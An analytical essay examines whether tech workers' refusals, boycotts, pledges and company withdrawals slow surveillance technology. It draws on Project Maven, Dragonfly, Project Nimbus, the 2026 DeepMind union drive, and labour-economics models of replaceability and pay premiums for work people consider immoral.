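# Whether boycotts and refusal to work can slow the development of surveillance technology

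## What refusal and boycott mean, and who builds surveillance technology

Surveillance technology identifies, tracks or monitors people. It includes face recognition, phone interception, licence-plate readers, spyware, and the cloud and data systems behind them. Some people who object to such a tool refuse to build it. Others sign a public pledge, stop buying from the company that makes it, or organise their colleagues to refuse. People have long disputed whether these acts slow the technology or only change who builds it.

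People still disagree about whether boycotts and refusal to work can slow surveillance technology because the record supports more than one reading. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling face recognition software. Soon afterward, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition product, Rekognition, for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) traces these decisions to years of work by academics, civil-rights groups and Amazon's own staff. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from cloud services it was using to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

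Yet surveillance kept spreading. The US Department of Homeland Security plans to increase the number of surveillance towers along the country's borders from 830 to 2,300 by 2034 (Gullo, 2026, *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders*). Hong Kong's police said in November 2026 that they would add face recognition to the city's camera network, according to the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest (*Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…*, 2026). *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, counted 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware trade between 1992 and 2024. The think tank's first count, a year earlier, found 435. Much of that rise comes from better searching, since only 43 of the 130 new entries had started up in 2024.

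### The supply chain

A surveillance system usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it, and at each stage somebody could hold something back.

Surveillance technology often starts as research in a university or company laboratory. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) covered three decades of papers from the leading conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and searched every patent that cited them for words that indicate surveillance. Among the 1990s papers that had led to any patent, half had led to a surveillance patent; among those from the 2010s, 79 per cent had. A patent that mentions surveillance is not yet a working product, so the figures show what inventors intended more than what anyone sold. The United States and China lead by a wide margin, as Nature Asia (2025) noted when the study appeared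 in the journal *Nature*, but the pattern held across institutions, countries and subfields, so it is hard to identify a small group of researchers whose refusal would have cut off the supply of methods. Researchers can also decline to work on a topic or to publish, but they cannot withdraw a method once it is in print.

Surveillance systems also depend on companies that supply parts. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) gives an unusually full list of the suppliers behind the firewall that Pakistan's authorities use to monitor internet traffic and block websites. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, supplied the technology for the current version. Niagara Networks, an American firm, provides hardware that taps fibre-optic cables, and the French group Thales provides a licensing component. Geedge's machines will not work without the Thales component, according to slides on the investigation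 from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body (the IETF's *Shadows of control*). Thales might therefore be able to block such a system by withholding its component, although refusing a new licence is probably easier than disabling one already sold. Niagara is less directly connected to the surveillance. It told Reuters that it does not know who the end users are or how they use its products, as The New Arab reported in *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*.

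Cloud companies are better placed to withhold their services, because they keep running them after the sale. Israel's Unit 8200 turned to Microsoft after concluding that its own infrastructure could not handle a whole population's phone calls. Microsoft could end the arrangement by disabling subscriptions, a power that Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, likens to a "kill switch" in private hands. But a supplier can sign that power away. In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, known as Project Nimbus. Under the contract, neither company may shut down its services or deny them to particular government entities, as Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

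A third kind of company assembles the parts into a product and sells it under its own name. Examples are Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers to American towns, and NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Engineers at such a firm can refuse to write the code, and managers can refuse a customer, but the product may still reach its user through intermediaries. Graham and colleagues found ten resellers or brokers of spyware in Mexico alone, and Mexican agencies bought Pegasus through such intermediaries, under contracts that appear to have disguised both the goods and the maker. A later brief in the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* series describes resellers who work from countries with light regulation and sell products in markets the maker could not reach directly.

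Someone else can also add a capability after the sale. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Vidizmo was offering to run face recognition on data exported from Flock's cameras. Even if a Flock engineer had refused to build that feature, Flock's customers might still have been able to get it.

The buyer is at the end of the chain, and is often a police force or an intelligence service, sometimes a private firm. Buyers can withhold money, as can the council or the voters who control their budgets, but this works only when the technology has to be bought. Lipton and Hamid (2026), in *"Free" Surveillance Tech Still Comes at a High and Dangerous Cost*, point out that vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors have long given local police free equipment, which bypasses local oversight. Large buyers also use many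 suppliers. Cushing (2026), in *surveillance tech*, a page of the website Techdirt, described a leaked list of the dozens of tools available to officials at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), from phone location data to face recognition apps. One supplier's refusal would remove one item from that list.

The length of the chain also affects whether workers can refuse, because nobody can refuse to take part in a project without knowing what it is. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), a study of 44 American tech workers and union organisers, cites earlier research in which engineers felt detached from the consequences of their work because each of them handled only a module of it.

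### Four forms of refusal

Individual refusal is one person declining a job or project, or resigning, on grounds of conscience. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori objected to military work broadly, of which surveillance is only a part. Liguori's own project was about routing electricity more efficiently, so the resignation took no labour away from the contracts. It could affect them only by influencing colleagues, managers or the public.

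An employee boycott is organised refusal or protest by a company's workers against a product or contract. In June 2018, about 500 Amazon employees signed an open letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement. The term is loose, since a letter alone withholds nothing, and most action by tech workers is similarly mild. Boag and colleagues sorted 150 ethics-related actions from an archive of tech-worker organising and found 73 letters and petitions but only 11 protest strikes. Workers only occasionally refuse outright to do the work, as a group of Google engineers attempted to do during the dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone images. Such organising goes back to at least around 1970, when Polaroid workers opposed their company's ties to apartheid South Africa. Sum and colleagues note that retaliation against workers who organise,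 including firings, has become increasingly common.

A customer boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a company or use its products. Flock's customers are towns, and Crow's Nest reported in November 2026 that at least ten local governments had moved to curb or drop its cameras. Ten separate decisions are not a boycott, though, unless somebody has co-ordinated them. Members of the public don't buy licence-plate readers, so as customers they can only put pressure on a company that sells them something else. MoveOn's petition *Tell AT&T*, for example, asks the telephone company not to extend a $90.8 million contract with ICE. The petitioners remind AT&T that it has more than 100 million customers in the country, but they don't ask those customers to leave.

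A professional pledge is a public promise by members of an occupation not to do a certain kind of work. After Donald Trump's first election, 2,843 tech workers signed the Never Again pledge of December 2016, promising not to help build databases that would identify people by race, religion or national origin. Unlike a strike, a pledge can cover work that the signers have not yet been offered.

All four differ from a withdrawal, which is a company's decision to end a contract, a product or a line of business. Workers and customers may push a company into withdrawing, but it may also withdraw because the business was small, the lawsuits were expensive or the owners wanted to sell.

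### What it would mean to slow the technology

"Meaningfully slow" could refer to several results. The clearest is that the buyer cancels a project and finds no other way to carry it out. The buyer may instead get the capability later than it otherwise would have, which is net delay. Or it may get the capability on time but pay more, for instance because it now has to go through brokers, who tend to drive up prices in the spyware trade. Higher prices matter most where budgets are fixed and a more expensive system means fewer cameras. The buyer may also have to settle for lower quality, such as a face recognition system that makes more mistakes, although a less accurate system can be worse for the people it misidentifies.

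The last result is a legal limit on use, in which a statute, court ruling or local ordinance restricts what the buyer may do with the tool, whoever sells it. For example, the Board of Alders in Milford, Connecticut, voted unanimously in 2026 to require approval before the city expands its surveillance. Unlike a company's promise, such a rule still applies if the buyer changes suppliers. Boag and colleagues argue that, without legislation, the vendors that withdrew from face recognition in 2020 could return to the market once they no longer feared a backlash.

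A withdrawal alone is not evidence of any of the five, because the customer may replace the lost supplier or worker with another, which is called substitution. Pakistan's firewall shows how complete substitution can be. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied the first version, installed in 2018, and left the country in 2023. Geedge's technology, which Amnesty International calls more advanced, replaced it that year and at first ran partly on repurposed Sandvine equipment. In the Microsoft case, unnamed Israeli military officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data before the cut-off and had lost no operational capability. They had every reason to say this even if it was false, and they did not say how much money and effort the move took.

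Judging the effect of a refusal requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Let T₁ be the date on which the buyer has a working capability after the refusal, and T₀ the date on which it would have had one otherwise. The net delay is T₁ − T₀. Suppose a police force plans to switch on a camera network in March, but its supplier pulls out and a rival's network goes live in September. If the original project was already running four months late, it would have gone live in July, so the refusal accounts for only two of the six months' delay. If the buyer already has the capability and loses it, the effect is the number of months without it, minus any months when it would have been out of service anyway.

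T₀ has to be estimated, whereas T₁ is a known date. An investigator can take T₀ from the project's schedule before the dispute began, but large technical projects often run late anyway. Another method is to look at agencies that kept their supplier, if they are similar enough to compare. Both methods need documents that police forces and intelligence services seldom publish. The effect of a single worker's refusal depends on replaceability, meaning how far someone else does the work that the refuser would have done. An employer who fills the post in a month with an equally good engineer loses about a month of one person's labour. An employer who can find only a weaker candidate loses more, and this may lower the quality of the work without delaying it.

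By the same test, an increase in towers and spyware firms does not show that refusal has failed, because without refusal there might have been even more of them, or the same number sooner. It therefore takes separate evidence to show that a company withdrew, that its customer lost the capability, and that the law changed.

People hold four competing views about what such evidence will show. The first is that some skills are so scarce that the people who have them can stop a project by refusing to work on it. The second is that someone else will do the work, so refusal changes little except who builds the system. The third is that refusal has its effect indirectly, by shaming the company and exposing facts, which may lead to new laws. The fourth is that people who leave give up their influence over the technology and could do more to restrain it by staying and objecting.

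## The view that withheld skills can stop a project

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told a reporter in 2019 that researchers who dislike what a company does should "vote with their feet", and that they have power because they are in short supply. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) develops this remark into an argument about bargaining. In 2026, DeepMind staff are using the same argument against Google.

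### Why scarce workers have leverage

Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI specialists were strong in both respects. Their employers could not easily replace them or keep operating with very few staff, and anyone who left could find another well-paid job. Even specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Software also needs constant upkeep, so a company cannot wait out a dispute by selling what it has already made. Google is more exposed than Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on large clients, because Google needs the public's goodwill.

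Tarnoff argues in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, a history sympathetic to the organisers, that such workers may not even need to strike. Managers at the top technology firms fear bad morale, because unhappy engineers leave, put off recruits and work less hard. An angry letter can therefore hurt a company even if its signers keep working. If Tarnoff is right, it matters less that tech workers have written far more letters than they have held strikes. A DeepMind researcher quoted by Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, similarly said that staff leverage had never been very direct and worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

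The specialists also have to act together. Belfield thought they could, because they went to the same few conferences and shared strong professional norms. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced they would stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre linked to the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons, though this changed little if it had never planned to do so. There was also some evidence that AI workers were willing to leave their jobs. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers.

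Belfield treats such a group as a "veto player", meaning a party whose agreement is needed before anything changes. The US government and the managers of technology companies had apparently assumed that they could decide between themselves whether the companies did military work, but the companies' employees turned out to be part of the decision too.

Belfield's conclusions about workers' power are cautious. Activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology firms. But few of the workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public. Universities were training more specialists, and nobody knew how scarce they were, since estimates of the world's supply ran from about 22,400 to 300,000. Belfield also expected workers' power to shrink if companies moved from research to implementation,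 which needs less skill. This matters for surveillance because a licence-plate reader that already works needs fewer researchers with rare skills than an experimental system does.

Workers with scarce skills have power over their own employer, but the customer can still get the technology if another firm can find people to build it. That depends on the wider labour market.

### Project Maven and Dragonfly

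Google in 2018 was about as favourable a place to try this as the organisers could have hoped for, because it employed many of the scarce specialists, sold to the public, and let its staff argue with management on thousands of internal mailing lists and a company social network.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google joined that September through a contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Employees who found out complained through official channels without success. In February 2018 they began circulating a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the press reported the contract in March. The letter asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. It eventually drew more than 4,000 signatures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's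 *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*. That is about 4 per cent of the full-time workforce Google reported internally a year later.

Some employees went beyond signing and resigned or refused to do the work, according to PBS News Hour. AI News (2019) reported that at least a dozen quit. On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It then published AI Principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

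The sums involved help to explain why Google gave way. Managers had told staff that Maven was "only" a $9 million project. At the salaries Belfield cites, that would pay between 18 and 30 AI specialists for a year, so a few dozen departures could have cancelled out the gain. But leaked messages showed that executives thought Maven could grow into a contract worth $250 million a year and lead to other defence work (The Intercept, 2019). A dozen resignations are trivial beside that, so Google presumably feared something larger, such as years of difficulty in hiring or damage to its public reputation.

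The concession was limited, because Google kept working on Maven for nine more months rather than cancelling the contract. In October 2018 it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its new principles and that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the staff deserve only part of the credit.

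In August 2018 staff also learned that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Reporters found that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers, which would have made it a tool for surveillance as well as censorship. Employees circulated another letter, and several resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. Two employees who helped circulate the letter warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November hundreds of staff signed another letter, this time publicly. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a US Senate hearing that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

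It is hard to say how much the staff contributed to Dragonfly's cancellation, because American politicians in both parties had also attacked the project and Google's own privacy reviewers had objected to the way the team was using data. The Chinese authorities lost little, since Baidu and other Chinese search engines were already censoring results for them. The staff helped keep Google out of a market, but they did not leave the Chinese government without surveillance.

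### Who did the Maven work after Google

Maven is a better test because the Pentagon wanted something Google was already providing. Accounts of who replaced Google conflict, partly because the project involved several jobs.

Google worked on image recognition for Project Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that when Google's contract ended in 2019, the Maven team kept using its algorithms and had another company maintain them. Google helped with the handover. Kent Walker, a senior vice-president, told staff in an email that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The arrangement lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the contractor and ended its work on Maven, which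 cut off Google's algorithms more abruptly than the protest had.

By then other suppliers were working on Maven. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began Maven-related work in 2019 under a contract worth about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 under one worth about $20 million. Both contracts were for identifying objects in drone and other aerial footage, which is close to what Google had done. Rebellion Defense, one of the smaller firms that worked on Maven, reportedly failed at it.

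Palantir, which many accounts name as Google's successor, became the project's main contractor, but it began in 2018 with a different task from Google's. It worked on a platform where analysts could view the drone video and the objects that the algorithms had detected. Jack Poulson, who now researches military contracts, has therefore questioned the story that Palantir and the arms company Anduril took over from Google. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson also points out that it is unclear from public records what Microsoft and Amazon still do for the project.

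Whether Google's exit delayed Maven is harder to settle, but the exit did worry the Pentagon. Robert Work, who had started the project as deputy defence secretary, said he was "alarmed" (Engadget, 2018). The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews with senior officials, described a department "reeling" from the rejection. Maven's former head, General Jack Shanahan, called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine" (Breaking Defense, 2019). These officials were worried about whether technology companies would work with them in future, and none of them said that Maven had stopped.

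The dates suggest that the protest did not slow Maven. The military was using Maven at more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. Google's algorithms stayed in service in Afghanistan until its contract ended, and another firm maintained them there for most of the following year. Google had given nine months' notice, which allowed the Pentagon to plan. For the capability that the military already had, there is no visible gap between T₀ and T₁, as the previous section uses those terms.

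A loss of quality is more plausible. Google might have improved the software faster than its successors did, and more than half of the early versions' detections were wrong. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone feeds had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay. He had an obvious interest in the project's reputation, and other problems could have slowed Maven. For example, special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Outsiders can hardly check his claim because the Pentagon has classified the budget and for years has kept the project's records out of reach of freedom-of-information requests.

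Any delay was temporary. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, reports that the platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, when the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion. In 2026 the US military used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had been winding down until Maven revived it. By Belfield's reasoning, Palantir is harder for the public to embarrass than Google, so the 2018 tactics would probably have worked less well against the project's new main contractor.

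### How Google became harder to move

Over the next seven years Google reduced its exposure to this kind of protest, though some of the changes may have had other motives.

Google had never given up military work altogether. In the email about the Maven handover, Walker said that the company was still exploring work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. It later won a small contract to supply the Pentagon and the Army National Guard with AI for processing aerial imagery, according to Poulson. That work is close to what its staff had protested against in 2018.

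In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, an Israeli contract that bars them from cutting off service. According to Breese, training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israeli state departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Google has said that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. In October 2025 the magazine *+972* and the website Local Call published further leaked documents, which indicated that the two companies had also agreed to alert Israel by secret code if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data.

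The ban on suspending service weakens the workers' position in a way that Belfield's paper did not anticipate. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by letting a contract expire. Satisfying them over Nimbus would mean breaking a contract still in force and facing any penalties, so the staff would have to threaten a much larger loss.

Google also began to punish protest more severely. In April 2024 opponents of Nimbus held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people within days and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

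Google had meanwhile made it harder for employees to find one another. After Maven, it closed many internal mailing lists and the company social network, according to Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over the project and spoke to Fortune (2026). The Maven organisers had used those tools.

In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. The promise was the broadest concession staff had won in 2018, and it lasted less than seven years. Because it was company policy, Google could change it without anyone else's agreement.

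### Google and DeepMind in 2026

Protest picked up again in 2026 as the Trump administration stepped up deportations. Bloomberg Law's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) reported that by 6 February more than 900 Google employees had signed a petition asking the company to cut its ties with the Department of Homeland Security. They objected to Google's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement and with Customs and Border Protection. Google declined to comment.

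In April more than 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai not to let the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks. At the end of the month Google signed the deal anyway, allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". A Google spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security and still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. Critics told Fortune that the deal contained few enforceable limits. The letter was a close test of the organisers' view because it reached management before the company had committed itself, but it did not stop the deal.

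DeepMind's British staff then sought formal union recognition. Some had been working towards a union since February 2025, when Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. In May 2026 DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite. Only staff who had already joined the union could vote. The members want Google to end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, restore the old promise and set up an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

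Such a right would make it safer for an individual to refuse, since objectors could keep their jobs. It would slow a project only if so many people used it that managers could not find others to do the work. The union's campaign also includes plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Such strikes would test the theory much more directly than a letter does.

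The talks have gone slowly. On 20 May Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to negotiate through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that this opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented the offer as a historic first. By November the union was complaining that management had treated the meetings as a formality. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support to trigger a ballot. Google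 says it has acted in good faith throughout.

At the start of December the staff still had no date for their vote, though Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that they expected it soon. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 staff, while earlier reports said about 1,000. Even winning the vote might not give them a say over the contracts. Management argues that staff may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law gives this some support, because when the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. The right to refuse a project would therefore still depend on pressure.

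Biddle reported that Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using up sick leave and holiday. Liguori had earlier tried to raise Nimbus with colleagues, but a senior manager turned down a request to discuss it at a team meeting, and the company deleted links to news articles that contained the word "genocide". More DeepMind staff resigned over the military contracts around the same time, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which relays the BBC, and Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026).

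Liguori's resignation did win a concession from Google. DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff from disparaging the company for life. Liguori published the terms and criticised Google anyway, at the risk of a lawsuit. In early November a Google executive told the company's British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Former employees can now speak more freely about what Google builds, which may help later campaigns. Google gave up little, however, and its military contracts did not change.

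### What had changed since 2018

Google's staff persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon project in 2018 but failed to keep it out of another in 2026. Belfield's argument would suggest the labour market as the first explanation. In 2018 an engineer who quit could easily find other work. Since then technology companies have laid off many people and put the money into AI, which they hope will replace some of their remaining engineers. Current and former Google employees told Fortune that this had weakened their bargaining power. More than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). That is slightly more than signed the Maven letter and about seven times as many as signed the letter about the 2026 Pentagon deal. Google's employees can evidently still organise in large numbers without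 their old mailing lists, but fewer were willing to sign an objection to military work, whether because they feared for their jobs or because they minded it less.

But some workers are still in demand. Employees interviewed by Steinhorn say that DeepMind has made no layoffs in years and that its personnel department worries about people leaving. Steinhorn's newsletter favours the union, and the employees have reason to exaggerate their own importance, but the claim fits what is known of the market for top AI researchers. If it is true, Google went ahead with the Pentagon deal despite objections from some of the people it would find hardest to replace, so scarcity alone was not enough to stop the deal. The employees think that this scarcity may not last, and want a union before the company can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

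Retaliation has probably had an effect as well, though it is difficult to measure. Anyone asked to sign a letter in 2026 knew about the dismissals of 2024, and one DeepMind employee would speak to WIRED only anonymously, for fear of a backlash. However, a new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

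The political climate changed more sharply. In 2018 the US government was more hurt than vengeful over Maven, and the Pentagon then tried to win over Silicon Valley's engineers and launched several initiatives on AI ethics. But in 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon punished the company by telling the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers therefore had to weigh their staff's anger against the government's. Several of Google's competitors had also agreed to similar deals, so Google would have stood out if it refused.

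Contract terms explain only part of the difference. They help explain the failure over Nimbus, where Google had signed away its right to stop. They cannot explain the Pentagon deal, because the 600 employees wrote before Google had signed anything, when it was as free to refuse as it had been in 2018. But by then refusing had worse consequences for Google, and far fewer employees were threatening action that would hurt the company if it accepted.

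## The view that someone else will do the work

After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon had other companies carry on the work. People who doubt the value of refusal expect this nearly every time. They think that if an engineer turns down a job on a surveillance system, the employer will hire another engineer, and if a company pulls out, a competitor will sign the contract.

### The replaceability argument

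The best-known version of the argument comes from the ethics of careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turned this one down, somebody almost as good would take it and save perhaps nine lives a week. Sophie's own contribution is therefore one life a week.

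MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie considers becoming an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she declines, another engineer will take the job and produce about as much carbon dioxide, perhaps more, since a typical petroleum engineer cares less about emissions than she does. Sophie would make matters worse only if she did more harm than her replacement, and she could give much of her salary to charity. MacAskill classes both this job and jobs in the arms industry as "morally controversial", a category that would presumably include surveillance jobs too.

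The argument assumes that the employer has other suitable applicants and that whoever it hires will do much the same work. If both assumptions are true, one person's refusal prevents very little harm. MacAskill still rules out careers such as contract killing and child trafficking, for several reasons besides their effects.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill helped to found, spread the argument and later warned people against relying on it too heavily. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that anyone who wants to be confident that a job has little impact because someone else would do it needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one the charity had done for doctors. It suggests asking prospective employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and says that a person who suits a job well is probably not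 especially replaceable.

Defence-technology executives make a similar argument about countries. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, wrote in a 2023 essay for the New York Times that America's adversaries would not pause their work on military AI while Americans debated its merits. This claim differs from MacAskill's because a Chinese engineer who builds a system for the Chinese state does not replace an American who refused to build one for the Pentagon. The Pentagon still lacks the system. Karp's appeal to American engineers makes sense only if they are hard to replace, since their reluctance would not matter to national security if other Americans would always do the work.

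### A model of the labour market

Many cases fall between the scarce specialist who can stop a project by refusing to work and the engineer whom an employer replaces at once. A simple model from labour economics shows how these cases differ.

Suppose a share *s* of the people able to do some kind of work refuse to do it. Let *e* be the elasticity of supply, meaning the percentage by which the labour on offer grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. Let *d* be the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number: the percentage by which employers cut the labour they hire when pay rises by 1 per cent. If pay rises by a percentage *p*, the labour on offer changes by *e·p − s*, because higher pay draws people in while the refusers stay out. The labour employers want changes by *−d·p*. Pay settles where the two are equal:

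*e·p − s = −d·p*, and therefore *p = s/(e + d)*

Employment falls by *d* times the rise in pay, or *s·d/(e + d)*. These formulas are approximations that work best for small changes.

If 100 of 1,000 ordinary software engineers refuse, *s* is 10 per cent. Many other people can do their work, so this example assumes that *e* is 3. It also assumes that *d* is 0.5. Pay then rises by 2.9 per cent, which attracts about 86 replacements, and total work falls by only 1.4 per cent.

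Refusal has more effect among specialists with rare skills, because higher pay attracts few newcomers. If *e* is 0.5, *d* is still 0.5 and 100 of 1,000 specialists refuse, pay rises by 10 per cent and attracts 50 replacements, so work falls by 5 per cent. Half of the refused work goes undone, compared with a seventh for the ordinary engineers. Spyware makers are probably closer to the specialists' case, because they recruit from a small pool of hackers.

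All these elasticities are illustrative, but they show roughly how large an effect to expect. If a project needs two years of work and progress depends only on the amount of labour, losing 1.4 per cent of that labour delays it by about eleven days, and losing 5 per cent delays it by more than five weeks. Real projects are less regular, since one key person's absence can hold up everyone else.

The customer's flexibility matters as much as the workers' scarcity. A government that has decided to watch a border or run a wiretapping system will not give up a tenth of the system because engineers have become a tenth more expensive. Salaries are often a small part of the total cost, and the government can pass the increase on to taxpayers, so its *d* is low. If *d* is 0.1 in the specialists' case, their refusal raises pay by nearly 17 per cent but reduces work by less than 2 per cent. A town with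 a fixed sum to spend on engineers must buy about 1 per cent less labour for every 1 per cent rise in pay. Its *d* is therefore 1, and the same refusal cuts the work by almost 7 per cent. By this reasoning, refusal should hold back a small police department more than a national intelligence agency.

The loss of work from a refusal also shrinks over time. In the first months, an employer can choose only among people who already have the skills, so *e* is low. Later, others train or move in from neighbouring fields, and *e* rises. Refusal is therefore more likely to delay a system than to prevent it.

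The model assumes that everyone in a group is interchangeable and that work shrinks gradually as people refuse. It leaves out thresholds, where enough people refuse that a manager drops the project altogether.

### What employers pay for work that people think immoral

If enough people refuse a kind of work, employers should have to pay more for it. Adam Smith made this point in 1776, when he attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers and dancers to the low repute of their occupations. MacAskill likewise writes that morally controversial careers often pay more because fewer people want them. This is in slight tension with the replaceability argument. If employers have to pay extra to fill these posts, the people who refuse them are having some effect, though perhaps only on the employer's wage bill.

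*Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) describes early evidence on such pay, which Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, collected in 1996. Cornell undergraduates told Frank they would accept 50 per cent less pay to write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes. Public-interest lawyers also earned much less than associates at private firms. The students were answering a hypothetical question, though, and people may be less willing to give up pay when the salary is real.

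Frank therefore also looked at what Cornell graduates earned. According to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, the study matched graduates' salaries and employers with their courses and grades, and with other people's ratings of how socially responsible each job and employer was. Among graduates of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those in more responsible jobs earned substantially less. A later study of more than 100,000 full-time employees in Norway also found that men earned less at firms with a responsible reputation, but the difference for women was small or absent. This suggests that the effect varies a good deal between groups of workers, or that the job categories were too coarse to detect it.

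These studies mostly compare good employers with ordinary ones. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) studied work that people think is wrong. They asked 177 Swiss students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral, and compared the ratings with wages from a national survey covering 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for factors such as age, experience and managerial duties, they found that hourly pay was 14.8 per cent higher for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings were spread) of perceived immorality.

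The researchers had chosen those industries themselves, and worried that they might have favoured ones that fitted their theory. They therefore had assistants who did not know the study's purpose pick 50 industries instead. The premium fell to 7.4 per cent with students' ratings and 9.1 per cent with ratings from a broader sample of the Swiss public. These lower figures are probably more reliable, but the industries could still differ in other ways that affect pay. For example, the researchers had classed lending as immoral, and financial firms may pay well for reasons unrelated to workers' moral objections. Surveillance was not among the industries they had classed as immoral.

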